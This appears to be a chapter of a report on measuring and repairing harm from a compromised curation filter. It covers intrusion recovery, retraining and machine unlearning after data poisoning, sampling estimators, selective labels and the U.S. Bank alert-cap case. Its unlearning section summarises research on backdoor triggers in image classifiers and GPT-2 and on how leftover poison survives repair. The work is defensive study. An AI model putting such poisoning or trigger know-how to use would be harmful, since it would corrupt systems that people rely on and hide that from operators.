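Retro needs someone to find the attack first, but Warp needs only the security patch that would have prevented it (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011, *Intrusion recovery for database-backed web applications*). Warp applies the patch to the old code and re-runs past requests that used that code. A request that gives the same result as before did not exploit the flaw. If the result differs, Warp rolls back the affected parts of the database and re-runs whatever depended on them.

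Warp also records what users typed and clicked, and repeats those actions in a copy of their browser on the server. Some actions no longer make sense after the repair, such as an edit to a page that the attacker created. Warp saves these conflicts and prompts the user to resolve them at their next login.

The researchers tested Warp on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, with 100 users per test. They used five real software flaws and one administrator's mistake.

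| Attack or mistake | Database queries re-run | Original time (seconds) | Repair time (seconds) | Users with conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious script sent back by the site | 258 of 24,746 | 180 | 18 | 0 |
| Malicious script saved in a wiki page | 293 of 24,740 | 179 | 17 | 0 |
| Commands inserted into a database query | 524 of 24,541 | 178 | 30 | 0 |
| Administrator gave a user too much access | 185 of 24,326 | 177 | 11 | 1 |
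| Victims logged in to the attacker's account | 19,799 of 24,578 | 175 | 1,645 | 0 |
| Victims tricked into clicking on a hidden page | 23,227 of 24,641 | 174 | 1,752 | 3 |

Warp repaired all six. The last two repairs took about ten times as long as the original activity because the patch affected every page visit. In normal use, Warp reduced the number of pages the server could handle by 24% to 27% and stored 2 to 3.2 gigabytes of logs a day, so a one-terabyte disk would hold about a year's worth. A later thesis, *Automated intrusion recovery for web applications*, extends the approach to attacks that spread from one application to another.

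Neither system can undo what has happened outside the computer. Warp can't reverse the disclosure of private data, although it can help identify the people affected. Retro can't erase what someone has already read, so it emails them the difference between what they saw and what they would have seen without the attack. The tip-line agency could similarly send its investigators the reports that the filter hid from them.

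### What carries over to a curator

The agency could treat the deletion of note 88 as a patch and apply it from month one. It would rescore the reports that the filter had read alongside the note, then trace the later effects. It should compare forwarding decisions rather than scores, because retraining changes almost every score slightly. If every changed score counted as a difference, the agency would have to re-run everything, as happened in Warp's two slowest tests.

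Month one is easy to re-run. The clean filter forwards 15 of the company's reports, 14 of which the compromised filter hid. But retraining it for month two requires knowing which of those 14 reports investigators would have confirmed, and nobody investigated them. The agency could ask investigators to assess them now, retrain the filter on their findings, replay month two, and repeat this through month eight. With about 14 reports a month, this is feasible, although some witnesses will have left and some documents will have disappeared.

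A social media company can't ask a billion users what they would have clicked on in a feed they never saw, so it has to rely on their recorded behaviour. One of Warp's tests shows when such records stop being useful. Eight users edited wiki pages that an attacker had altered. Warp could transfer all eight users' edits to the clean page when the attacker had only added text, but when the attacker had overwritten the whole page, all eight edits produced conflicts because they made no sense on the original. Someone's clicks on a feed with one post missing are probably good evidence of what they would have done with the full feed. After six months of altered recommendations, they may follow different accounts and have different interests, so their recorded clicks are much weaker evidence.

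### Simulated users

An investigator can replace the missing behaviour with simulated users. The simulation needs rules for how likely a person is to click on each post, whether seeing a topic repeatedly changes their interest in it, and when they stop scrolling. Pedreschi and colleagues warn that such simulations rest on strong assumptions and may not reflect real behaviour. The results can depend more on the rules than on the curator, as they did in the simulations of niche content described earlier.

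Even one uncertain number can matter a great deal. Suppose a fault removes 1,000 views of a post, and each view normally leads to an average of *r* further views through sharing. The total loss is

views lost = 1,000 ÷ (1 − *r*)

The post lost 2,000 views if *r* is 0.5 and 10,000 if *r* is 0.9. The investigator can't measure *r* well for this post, because few people had a chance to share it.

Outsiders also lack the data to check a simulation. According to Pedreschi and colleagues, most datasets record what users chose but not what the system had recommended beforehand, and platforms don't reveal how often they retrain. An operator with full exposure logs knows both. The operator can fit the simulation to one clean period, test whether it predicts another, and then test whether adding the known fault reproduces the compromised period. If the simulation fails either test, the investigator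 should discard it. Passing both tests supports the simulation but can't confirm what users would have done if the feed had not been compromised.

### A range instead of a single number

An investigator can also work out the highest and lowest figures that are consistent with the records. In the tip-line model, the main unknown is how many of the hidden reports investigators would have confirmed. Starting from 12 clean months, the agency can replay the eight months with monthly retraining under different assumptions:

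| Share of hidden reports investigators would have confirmed | Reports hidden over eight months |
|---|---|
| None | 79 |
| 30% | 103 |
| 40% | 112 |
| 50% | 122 |
| All | 188 |

The earlier replay's 112 is correct only if the hidden reports were about as good as those investigators normally receive. Without evidence about their quality, the agency should report a range of 79 to 188. If investigators read a sample of the hidden reports and judge that they would have confirmed between 30% and 50% of them, the range narrows to 103 to 122.

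None of these figures includes reports that people never sent. An open inquiry into the company might have encouraged more witnesses to write, and the archive can't be used to set an upper limit on how many. The agency could estimate the number from how many extra reports it usually receives after opening an inquiry into a similar firm, but it should give that estimate separately because the evidence for it is much weaker.

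### Repairing the filter

The agency also needs a filter it can use in month nine. It can quickly return to the version from before month one, but the next monthly retraining will bring the distortion back unless someone corrects the training data first. Deleting note 88 may not be enough either, because the filter may have written other notes while relying on it. The agency should use its provenance records to find and delete those too.

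The most dependable way to repair a small filter is to retrain it from scratch on corrected data. In the simple model, retraining without any of the company's reports from the eight compromised months would immediately return the filter to forwarding 15 a month.

Retraining works only if the operator finds enough of the bad data. Schoepf and Foster explain in *Potion* (2024) that any poisoned data left in the training set can teach the new model the same behaviour. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing repair methods quickly get worse when the operator has identified less than 80% of the manipulated data.

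Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, also found that leftover bad examples do more damage when they share a pattern. A few randomly mislabelled images affect little beyond themselves, but a few images with the same trigger can teach a model to respond to that trigger wherever it appears. The company's unread reports share an obvious pattern, the company's name. A search for poisoned data would also miss them, because the reports are genuine and accurately recorded as unconfirmed.

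Retraining a large model may cost too much, but an operator can plan ahead to reduce the work. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, describes splitting the training data into separate shards and training a small model on each. The curator combines their outputs, and removing an example means retraining only the model that used it. With 20 equal shards, removing one bad example would take about a twentieth of the work of retraining them all. But 100 bad examples scattered at random would probably affect every shard, so all 20 models would need retraining.

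Saved versions of a model from earlier in its training can also help. The method in *Revisiting the Past* (2025) uses them to estimate how unwanted data changed the model's weights, then reverses that change. It did better than earlier methods on three tests of forgetting in language models.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning methods are meant to remove the influence of chosen training examples without retraining the whole model. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight of these methods under favourable conditions. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and could use up to 10% of the computing power of the original training. The researchers used several kinds of attack on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model they had trained to judge film reviews. No method consistently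 matched retraining without the poisoned examples.

One of the film review attacks closely resembles the tip-line problem. It trained the model to give a chosen verdict whenever a review contained a particular word, such as "Disney". None of the methods tried against it fully removed the effect.

The results depended heavily on the attack. In one test, poisoned data had reduced the image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on the remaining clean data raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for full retraining. But the same method typically failed against attacks aimed at particular images. Three other methods left the classifier no more accurate than random guessing.

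A failed repair can also pass a standard check, which tests whether the model still responds to the deleted examples as if it had trained on them. Most of the methods did well on this check. Pawelczyk and colleagues then ran a stricter test. They added faint random noise to some training examples, used each method to remove those examples, and tested whether the model still carried a trace of that noise. No method removed the trace completely.

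The researchers suggest two reasons and support them with experiments on simpler models. Poisoned examples change a model's weights more than ordinary examples do, so undoing the change takes more computing power than the methods had. Poisoned examples also change the weights in directions that clean examples barely affect, so further training on clean data does little to reverse the damage.

Later methods have had more success. REM, developed by Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, adds new neurons to a network, steers the effects of the bad data into them, and then switches them off. It performed well on random errors, swapped categories and hidden triggers, even when the operator had identified only 10% of the bad data. However, the tests used fairly small image classifiers. In *MUBox* (2025), how well unlearning worked varied significantly with the type of poisoning, even though the operator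 had already identified all the poison.

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that a repair should target the changes a backdoor made and leave the model's normal task alone. This fits Pawelczyk and colleagues' second explanation, and the resulting method was broadly effective against existing backdoors. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning", still concludes that existing methods often fail to remove poisoned behaviour. But it relies on Pawelczyk and colleagues' results, so it isn't independent evidence against the newer methods.

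The tip-line agency has little reason to try unlearning, since its filter is small enough to retrain. Whatever repair it chooses, it should repeat the name-swap test after every monthly retraining for at least a year. In the example, the filter performed worst in the fifth month after the agency deleted the note.

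## Estimating what was hidden when replay is impossible

The tip-line agency can't replay its reports if its supplier has withdrawn the model or nobody kept a version from before the compromise. If the agency still has the rejected reports, it can estimate how many the filter hid by having people read some of them.

### Reading a sample of the rejected reports

Suppose reviewers randomly choose 400 of the 1,592 withheld reports about the company and find that 28 should have been forwarded. That is 7% of the sample, so the best estimate for all 1,592 reports is about 111.

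Another random 400 would probably have given a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies from one sample to the next:

standard error = *N* × √[(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) × ((*N* − *n*) ÷ (*N* − 1))]

*N* is the size of the pile, *n* the size of the sample, and *p* the share of the sample that deserved forwarding. Here the standard error is about 17.6 reports. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from roughly 77 to 146 reports. The last part of the formula narrows the range because the reviewers have read a quarter of the pile.

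The agency can act on the 28 reports immediately. The other 83 or so are among the 1,192 that nobody has read, so the agency would have to read all of those to help every sender.

The baseline is now human judgement, so the 111 includes any good reports that a clean filter would also have missed. It is close to the replay's 112 only because of the numbers chosen for the example.

A second sample can separate those ordinary misses from the effect of the compromise. Suppose the reviewers also read 400 of the 74,408 withheld reports about other companies and find 8, or 2%, that the filter should have forwarded. If the filter would normally have missed the same share of the company's reports, ordinary misses account for about 32 of the 111 and the compromise for the remaining 80 or so. The 95% range for that last figure is wide, about 39 to 120, because both samples add uncertainty.

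### Stratified sampling

Reviewers can get a more precise estimate from the same amount of reading if they know roughly where the good reports are. In stratified sampling, they divide the pile into groups, called strata, and take a separate random sample from each. The estimate is

total = Σ (size of stratum × share of its sample that deserved forwarding)

The filter's logged scores are an obvious way to form the strata. If the compromise lowered every score by the same amount, the best of the company's reports still rank near the top of that group.

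| Stratum | Reports | Read | Deserved forwarding | Estimate for stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 200 | 150 | 53 | 71 |
| Middle scores | 400 | 125 | 10 | 32 |
| Lowest scores | 992 | 125 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 1,592 | 400 | 64 | 111 |

The range narrows to roughly 88 to 133, and the reviewers find 64 good reports instead of 28. The figure for the lowest scores is fragile because it depends on one report. Finding two would have added another 8 to the total.

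If the penalty was erratic, the scores may be a poor guide to quality. The estimate would still be unbiased, because the reviewers sampled every stratum at random, but it would be no more precise than one from an ordinary sample. The reviewers can't skip the lowest-scored reports to save time, because the estimate would then completely miss a compromise that pushed the best reports to the bottom.

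### Blind review

Reviewers who know that a filter hid reports about this company will expect those reports to be good. The agency can reduce this bias by replacing company names with neutral labels and mixing the withheld reports with forwarded ones. The reviewers should not know which are which, and should see only the information available when each report arrived.

Mixing in forwarded reports also helps the agency account for the monthly limit. A reviewer who reads one report at a time may approve anything credible, even though only 500 reports could be forwarded each month. If the mixture includes forwarded reports from near the cut-off, the agency can count a withheld report as hidden only when reviewers rate it above those.

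Even a low reviewer error rate matters because most reports in the pile are weak. If reviewers wrongly approve 2% of undeserving reports, about 30 of the estimated 111 are mistakes. Having two people read each report independently shows how often reviewers disagree. The agency can also add old reports that investigators have already confirmed or found to be false, and count how many the reviewers get wrong.

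### U.S. Bank's capped alerts

Managers at U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest bank in the United States, deliberately limited how many alerts its monitoring system could produce; no attacker was involved. The bank sampled the alerts the system left out, then stopped sampling when the results were bad. The software was rule-based, apart from one component that scored how unusual each transaction was for the customer.

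Investigators at the bank examined each alert and decided whether to send a suspicious activity report (SAR) to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency. In 2004 the bank reviewed up to 1,500 alerts a month from the scoring component. By 2009 it had cut this limit to 500, although the bank had grown. It also capped alerts from the six of its 22 rules that produced the most. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) concludes that the bank kept the caps because they let it employ fewer investigators. Another setting prevented the rules from raising a new alert on any account that had triggered one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was.

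From 2007, staff tested the caps by investigating small samples of alerts that had missed the cut-off by less than 10%, according to the *Statement of Facts* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate. An internal memo in December 2009 reported 17 SARs from 47 tested alerts. (It gave the rate as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%.) In November 2011, staff calculated that an average of 50% of the alerts tested over the past year had led to a SAR. The rate ranged from 30% to 80% across the four rules tested.

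Staff wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank didn't have enough investigators to handle more alerts. In April 2012 it stopped the testing instead. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the customers involved would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The employee who came up with this argument had acknowledged that it relied on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers crossed the threshold.

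A new examiner from the bank's main regulator found evidence of the caps in 2014. When the OCC (2018) fined the bank $75 million, it noted that the regulator's 2015 order had required a look-back, which is an organised review of past cases after a screening system has failed. The bank re-examined old transactions without the caps, which produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late SARs, covering transactions worth $719,465,772.

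Only some of those SARs resulted from suppressed alerts. FinCEN breaks down the total as follows:

| What the look-back examined | Period | Late SARs | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert caps | Several six-month periods, July 2012 to June 2014 | 987 | Over $220 million |
| Rules, in a separate review | September 2015 to February 2016 | 541 | Over $90 million |
| Western Union transfers that the bank had not monitored | January to June 2014 | 431 | Over $12 million |
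| High-risk customers and cash vault services | Two periods, May 2014 to April 2015 | 162 | Over $380 million |

FinCEN attributes the top two rows, which total 1,528 SARs worth over $318 million, to alert suppression. They make up 72% of the late SARs but 44% of the money. The high-risk customers account for 8% of the SARs and more than half of the money, so which failure seems to have mattered most depends on whether you count SARs or dollars.

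The 541 are harder to interpret because they come from a period more than a year after the bank began removing its caps, and FinCEN doesn't explain why it counts them as alert suppression. 987 is therefore the safer figure for the caps alone. The prosecutors' *Complaint* (2018) gives the same total of 2,121 but itemises only 1,554, because it leaves out the 541 and 26 of the SARs on high-risk customers. Their press release, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, describes the look-back as covering six months, but the look-back combined several six-month periods.

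The law firm Paul, Weiss put the combined penalties at $613 million in *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). The penalties also covered other failings, including the bank's failure to report a customer who used it to launder money from illegal loans. FinCEN separately fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000 over the caps and related failures.

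### What the bank's figures can't show

The 50% rate from the bank's tests was too high to apply to every suppressed alert. The look-back's 24,179 alerts produced SARs at a rate of about 9%. A 50% rate would have predicted about 12,100 SARs, nearly six times the number the bank filed.

The test samples came from only four rules and from just below the cut-off, where the rejected alerts were most like the accepted ones. Further down, fewer alerts were probably worth reporting. A consultant hired in 2014 found lower rates in two other samples, despite using a looser standard than whether a SAR was filed. The consultant judged 26 of 68 accounts below the rules' limits (38%) to be "productive or potentially productive", and 21 of 97 below the scoring component's limit (22%).

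The 9% isn't a perfect comparison either, because the 24,179 alerts include those from Western Union transfers and high-risk customers. But the tip line shows how large this kind of error can be. Reviewers who read only the 200 highest-scoring withheld reports would find that about 35% deserved forwarding. Applying that rate to all 1,592 withheld reports gives about 560 hidden reports instead of 111.

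The bank capped its alerts from at least 2009 until 2014, but its look-back re-examined only parts of the period from July 2012. The late SARs from that review are therefore a lower bound on what the bank should have reported, assuming it was right to file them. FinCEN expected a review of the remaining time to find many more.

Evidence from earlier years supports this. The consultant estimated that the bank would have filed 561 more SARs between April 2006 and December 2008 if it had kept the scoring component's limit at 1,000 alerts a month. That estimate doesn't cover what a system with no limit would have found, or the effect of the caps placed on the rules.

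Multiplying the lower bound to get a total isn't safe, because the number of transactions, the caps and the customers all changed over the years. Suppose the tip-line agency reviewed only months seven and eight and found 28 hidden reports. Multiplying by four gives an estimate of 112 for all eight months, which is sound only if the filter hid reports at the same rate throughout. Reading a few reports from every month would test that assumption with little extra work.

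### Outcomes that exist only for selected items

U.S. Bank knew whether an alert would lead to a SAR only if someone had investigated it. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which a past decision determines which outcomes anyone can see. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem in machine learning. Medical researchers had already studied a similar problem, which they call verification bias. If doctors give a definitive test only to patients who look ill, a study of those patients can produce a wrong estimate of how accurate the initial screening was.

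*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail decisions to illustrate the problem. Courts want to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime if released. But if a judge keeps the defendant in jail, the defendant can't do either, so the records can't show whether the judge was right.

For the tip line, suppose investigators confirmed 3 of the 8 forwarded reports about the company. Applying that rate to the 1,592 withheld reports gives an estimate of about 600 that they could have confirmed. This estimate would almost certainly be too high, since the 8 got through because they scored well enough to overcome the penalty.

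*Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) shows the gap in real lending data. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have rejected. About 66% of these borrowers defaulted, meaning they fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those it had accepted in the usual way. Selection, which the study gives as the reason, can't account for all of this difference. Even if all 18,047 rejected applicants in the data had defaulted, the rate for accepted and rejected applicants together would have been about 58%. The random group must therefore have differed in some other way, perhaps because the company's applicants had changed over time.

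Training on selected cases can also make later models worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which learning only from accepted cases produces a model arbitrarily far from the right one.

### Weighting the items that got through

Some feeds choose partly at random, so even items that the curator disfavours have some chance of appearing. If the operator logged each item's propensity (the probability of showing it), an investigator can use the disfavoured items that did appear to represent those that did not. This is inverse propensity weighting:

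estimated total = Σ (*qᵢ* ÷ *pᵢ*) × *yᵢ*

The sum covers the items the curator showed. For item *i*, *pᵢ* is the logged propensity, *qᵢ* is the probability that a clean version would have shown it, and *yᵢ* is the outcome, such as 1 if the user shared the post and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a compromised feed has 1,000 posts from local newspapers, and a clean version would have had a 50% chance of showing each one. The compromise cut that chance to 10% for the 800 posts about one subject.

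| Posts | Propensity | Shown | Shared | Weight | Weighted shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 on the affected subject | 10% | 80 | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| 200 on other subjects | 50% | 100 | 40 | 1 | 40 |

The clean feed would have led to about 80 shares and the compromised one led to 48, so these newspapers lost about 32 shares to the compromise. Without the weights, an investigator would extrapolate from 48 shares on 180 posts to 133 shares on the 500 posts a clean feed would have shown. That estimate is far too high because the compromised feed disproportionately showed posts from the more popular group.

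Inverse propensity weighting gives the right answer on average if four assumptions hold:

- Every item that the clean curator might have shown had a propensity above zero.
- The propensities are correct.
- Nothing missing from the records affected both the selection and the outcome.
- An item's outcome did not depend on which other items appeared.

A curator that makes its own random choices automatically satisfies the assumption about missing records. The assumption may fail if people also influence the selection, as when an editor removes a post after a phone call that nobody logged. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that nobody can adjust for information they don't have. In one version of this problem, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) could recover only a range of possible answers.

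The last assumption is doubtful for most feeds. In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) consider it reasonable for a home page with one recommendation, but warn that it may fail in feeds with several posts or on social networks. For example, a post may get fewer shares if a better one appears beside it.

Weighting can also be very imprecise when propensities are small. If the feed had shown the affected posts with only 0.1% probability, each one shared would have counted as 500, and the estimate would have depended on whether one or two happened to appear.

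### The doubly robust estimator

An investigator could instead predict how often users would have shared each post and add up the predictions. This works even for posts with tiny propensities, but the result is only as good as the predictions. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, combine the two approaches. The doubly robust estimator starts with the predictions and uses the weighted outcomes to correct them:

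estimated total = Σ *qᵢ* × *mᵢ* + Σ (*qᵢ* ÷ *pᵢ*) × (*yᵢ* − *mᵢ*)

Here *mᵢ* is the predicted outcome. The left-hand sum covers every candidate, and the right-hand sum only the items shown. The estimator requires either the predictions or the propensities to be accurate, but not both. If the predictions are right on average, the corrections cancel out even if the propensities are wrong. If the propensities are right, the corrections remove any average error in the predictions. The other assumptions, including the one about missing records, must still hold.

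In practice, the prediction and the logged propensity will probably both be slightly wrong. Suppose the investigator predicts that users would share 15% of the affected posts, but the correct figure is 10%. The log also gives the propensity as 10%, but a bug had reduced it to 8%. The correct total for these 800 posts is 40 shares.

| Method | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60 | +20 |
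| Inverse propensity weighting | 32 | −8 |
| Doubly robust | 44 | +4 |

The doubly robust error is small because it depends on the product of the two mistakes. The prediction is 5 percentage points too high and the true propensity is 20% below the logged one, so the error is 20% of 5 points, or 1 point. A clean feed would have shown 400 of these posts, and 1% of 400 is 4.

Dudík and colleagues tested the methods on nine public datasets where they knew the correct answers and the propensities. Predictions alone were much more biased than the other two methods, and the doubly robust estimates varied less than those from weighting. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) applies the same combination of prediction and weighting to selective labels, assuming that the recorded data explain which cases were selected.

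### Items that had no chance of being shown

None of this helps the tip-line agency, because its filter has a strict cut-off. Every withheld report had a propensity of zero, and dividing by zero gives no answer. Software may still return a misleading number, because inverse propensity weighting uses only the reports that got through. It would count the 3 confirmed reports about the company and treat the other 1,592 as worthless. A clean filter would have forwarded 120 reports, and at the usual confirmation rate of 40%, 48 of them would have been confirmed.

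Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, give the exact size of this error:

error = − Σ *qᵢ* × (expected outcome of item *i*), over all items with *pᵢ* = 0

The logs alone are consistent with any number of deserving reports from 0 to 1,592, because the filter's selections and the investigators' findings would look the same whether all 1,592 reports were worthless or all were excellent. Collecting more logs doesn't narrow this range.

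Reading reports narrows that range. After the reviewers find 28 good reports among 400, the number of good reports must be between 28 and 1,220, since any of the 1,192 unread reports could be good. Because the reviewers chose the 400 at random, they can estimate a much tighter range of 77 to 146. *Hidden Tails* (2026) offers a method for deciding which missing outcomes to collect, ranking them by how much uncertainty each would remove per dollar.

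If nobody can obtain the missing outcomes, Sachdeva and colleagues suggest limiting the analysis to items that had some chance of being shown, or extrapolating from the items that were shown. Limiting the analysis would be honest but would exclude almost everything the tip-line investigator wants to know. Extrapolating might mean assuming that a withheld report about this company was as likely to be sound as a similar report about another firm. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes lenders' use of extrapolation to guess how rejected applicants would have repaid.

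Extrapolation is riskier after a compromise than in ordinary lending. *Fighting Sampling Bias* uses the scores that lenders' models gave rejected applicants to estimate how those applicants would have behaved. If the tip-line agency did the same with its filter's scores, the penalty on the company would carry over into the estimate. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) proposes learning from decisions that experts make consistently. That could help if experienced investigators had screened the reports, but here the compromised filter made the consistent decisions.

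*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution for feeds that always produce the same ranking. It uses the fact that people's clicks vary even when the order doesn't. In its example, an item has a 20% chance of a click under the old ranking and 48% under the new one, so whatever follows a logged click, such as a purchase, counts 2.4 times. The method assumes that what people do after clicking depends only on the item. It could help with a post that a compromised feed moved from position 3 to position 30, but not with one that users had no chance of seeing.

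### Forwarding some rejected items at random

An operator can prevent zero propensities by letting through a few rejected items at random while the curator is running. Stripe, a payments company, scores card payments for fraud and blocks those with high scores. It can't tell whether the cardholder would have disputed a blocked payment. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* explains how Stripe can find out by allowing a small share of these payments, such as 5%.

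In Manapat's invented example, 100,000 payments score above the cut-off. Stripe allows 5,000 of them, and 4,000 of those prove fraudulent. Each allowed payment represents 20 above the cut-off, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below the cut-off and go through as normal. The model therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 fraudulent payments, or 89%.

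The tip line has much less data. If the agency had forwarded 1% of rejected reports at random throughout the compromise, about 16 of the 1,592 on the company would have got through. Each would represent 100 reports, so one confirmed case implies 100 and two imply 200. If 111 of the reports were good enough for investigators to confirm, these are the likely results:

| Confirmed cases | Estimate | Probability |
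|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33% |
| 1 | 100 | 37% |
| 2 | 200 | 20% |
| 3 or more | 300 or more | 10% |

The agency would find nothing a third of the time. Finding nothing would be weak evidence that the filter was clean, because the pile could still contain almost 300 good reports (at 298, the chance of finding none falls to 5%). Manapat also describes a common way to calculate error bars, which is to resample the observed cases many times and see how much the estimate varies. With no confirmed cases, every resample gives zero, so the estimate looks perfectly precise.

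The filter rejects about 9,500 reports a month, so a 1% random sample would give investigators 95 of them. If these counted toward the limit of 500, they would take nearly a fifth of the places from reports the filter had ranked higher. Raising the rate to 5% would give a better estimate but fill almost every place.

Reading 400 old reports therefore gives the agency a much better count of what the filter hid. But a reviewer can only judge whether a report looks credible. The agency investigates a randomly forwarded report while the witness can still answer questions, so it shows the consequences of the filter's decision. For loans and card payments, reading is an even poorer substitute for random forwarding, because nobody can tell from an application whether the borrower will repay.

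Operators can also vary the rate at which they randomly allow payments the model would block. Manapat recommends allowing more payments just above the cut-off, where the model's predictions are least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at the highest scores. This saves money because the highest-scoring payments are the most likely to be fraudulent. But a compromised model could give an honest customer the highest possible score, and then almost none of that customer's payments would go through to reveal the mistake.

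Douglas and colleagues examine this trade-off mathematically. In a simulation with 10,000 possible recommendations, 1,000 records from a system that focused on the ten most promising were as informative as 100,000 from a system that chose uniformly. But uniform choice gives the smallest worst-case error when the operator knows neither what it will want to evaluate nor how people will respond. An agency that wants to catch a future compromise is closer to that position, because it can't predict which company an attacker will try to protect. It could raise the rate near the cut-off to improve the filter, but should keep a minimum rate for every report.

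The lottery should run on a separate machine, since an attacker who controls the filter could otherwise exclude the company from it. Investigators shouldn't know which reports came from the lottery, or they may give those reports less attention. But the log needs to mark them, because each one counts as 100 in the estimate, while a report the filter selected counts as one.

Random forwarding is harder to justify when the people it could harm haven't agreed to it. About 1,300 of Monedo's 1,967 randomly approved loans went bad, which hurt borrowers as well as the lender. A platform that let suspected malware through at random would expose its users to attack. It could instead send a random sample of blocked files to its own analysts, who can examine them without putting anyone else at risk.

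## How far people's decisions and beliefs followed the distorted output

The tip-line agency can now estimate that its filter hid about 112 reports. That figure measures the change in what investigators saw, but not how many investigations the agency missed, because investigators don't open a case on every report they read.

Suppose 30% of the hidden reports would have led to a case, compared with 10% of the reports that replaced them. A lower rate for the replacements is plausible, since they were the lowest-ranked reports that got through. The agency would then have lost about 34 cases and gained about 11. It should give both figures, not just the net loss of 22, because the 11 extra cases are real and concern other companies.

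The 34 could easily be too high. All the hidden reports name the same company, and if ten of them describe one bribe, they would have led to one case. The 30% is also harder to establish than the 10%, because nobody investigated the hidden reports at the time.

### A formula for cumulative influence

The same reasoning applies to beliefs, except that beliefs can fade:

influence = Σ *Dₜ* × *b* × *sₜ*

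The sum covers each week or month of the compromise. *Dₜ* is the difference between actual and baseline exposure in that period, *b* is the effect of one exposure, and *sₜ* is the share of the effect that remains on the date the investigator is asking about. In the tip line case, *D* totals −112 and *b* is 0.3 for the hidden reports, while *D* totals +112 and *b* is 0.1 for their replacements. The share *s* stays at 1 until someone reopens the hidden reports.

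An operator with good records can calculate *D*, using exposure logs for what people saw and a replay or a sample for the baseline. The operator can rarely determine *b* for beliefs from logs, because people who saw many posts on a subject may have gone looking for them. Measuring it usually takes an experiment that randomizes exposure. Measuring *s* takes another survey some time after the exposure ends.

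The value assumed for *s* can change the answer more than anything in the logs. Suppose a compromised feed shows each user 50 extra hostile posts a week for eight weeks, and each post lowers the user's opinion of a political party by 0.02 points on a 100-point scale. The extra posts then add one point of influence each week.

| Share of the effect left after each further week | Total at the end of week 8 | Total 12 weeks after the repair |
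|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 points | 0.0 points |
| 80% | 4.2 points | 0.3 points |
| 100% | 8.0 points | 8.0 points |

Research on vaccine-related Facebook links applied the first two terms to real data, though no curator had been compromised. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) describes how researchers combined experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourcing and machine learning to estimate the effect of 13,206 links on about 233 million US users. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more harm per view than unflagged ones. But they received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views, according to MIT Sloan, and unflagged links that encouraged doubt about vaccines had 46 times their total effect. One of these was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination. More than 50 million users saw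 it, according to CIDRAP's *Study*, and it drew over six times as many views as all the flagged links combined.

An investigator who examines only the worst posts that a faulty feed amplified could therefore miss most of its influence. But the Facebook estimates are about people's intentions to get vaccinated, which can change without their behavior changing.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

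Staff can sometimes resist a faulty system. The best evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault gave child-welfare workers wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with correct ones recomputed later.

The workers answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate, which they call screening in. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that predicts each child's risk of removal from home and of another call. It converts these predictions into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score for any child in the case. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" screen-in, but a worker can decline it with a supervisor's approval.

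The fault was that some of the database queries supplying the tool's inputs wrongly returned zero. Most of the scores were still right or nearly right. The researchers left out calls with no score, calls that the law required staff to investigate, and families already under investigation. This left 11,802 referrals up to December 2017, each a call about one or more children.

Staff clearly paid attention to the tool, because they screened in different cases after its introduction. Among cases whose correct score made screening in mandatory, the screen-in rate rose from 58% to 71%. The overall rate stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many cases as its resources allow.

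Staff didn't follow the tool blindly. They screened in 66% of the cases it showed as mandatory, but only 57% of those it wrongly showed as mandatory. The 66% includes the wrongly labelled cases, so the gap between right and wrong labels must have been more than nine points. It's harder to say how many needless investigations the wrong labels caused, because a child whose score should have been 17 was still at high risk, and staff might have investigated many of these families anyway.

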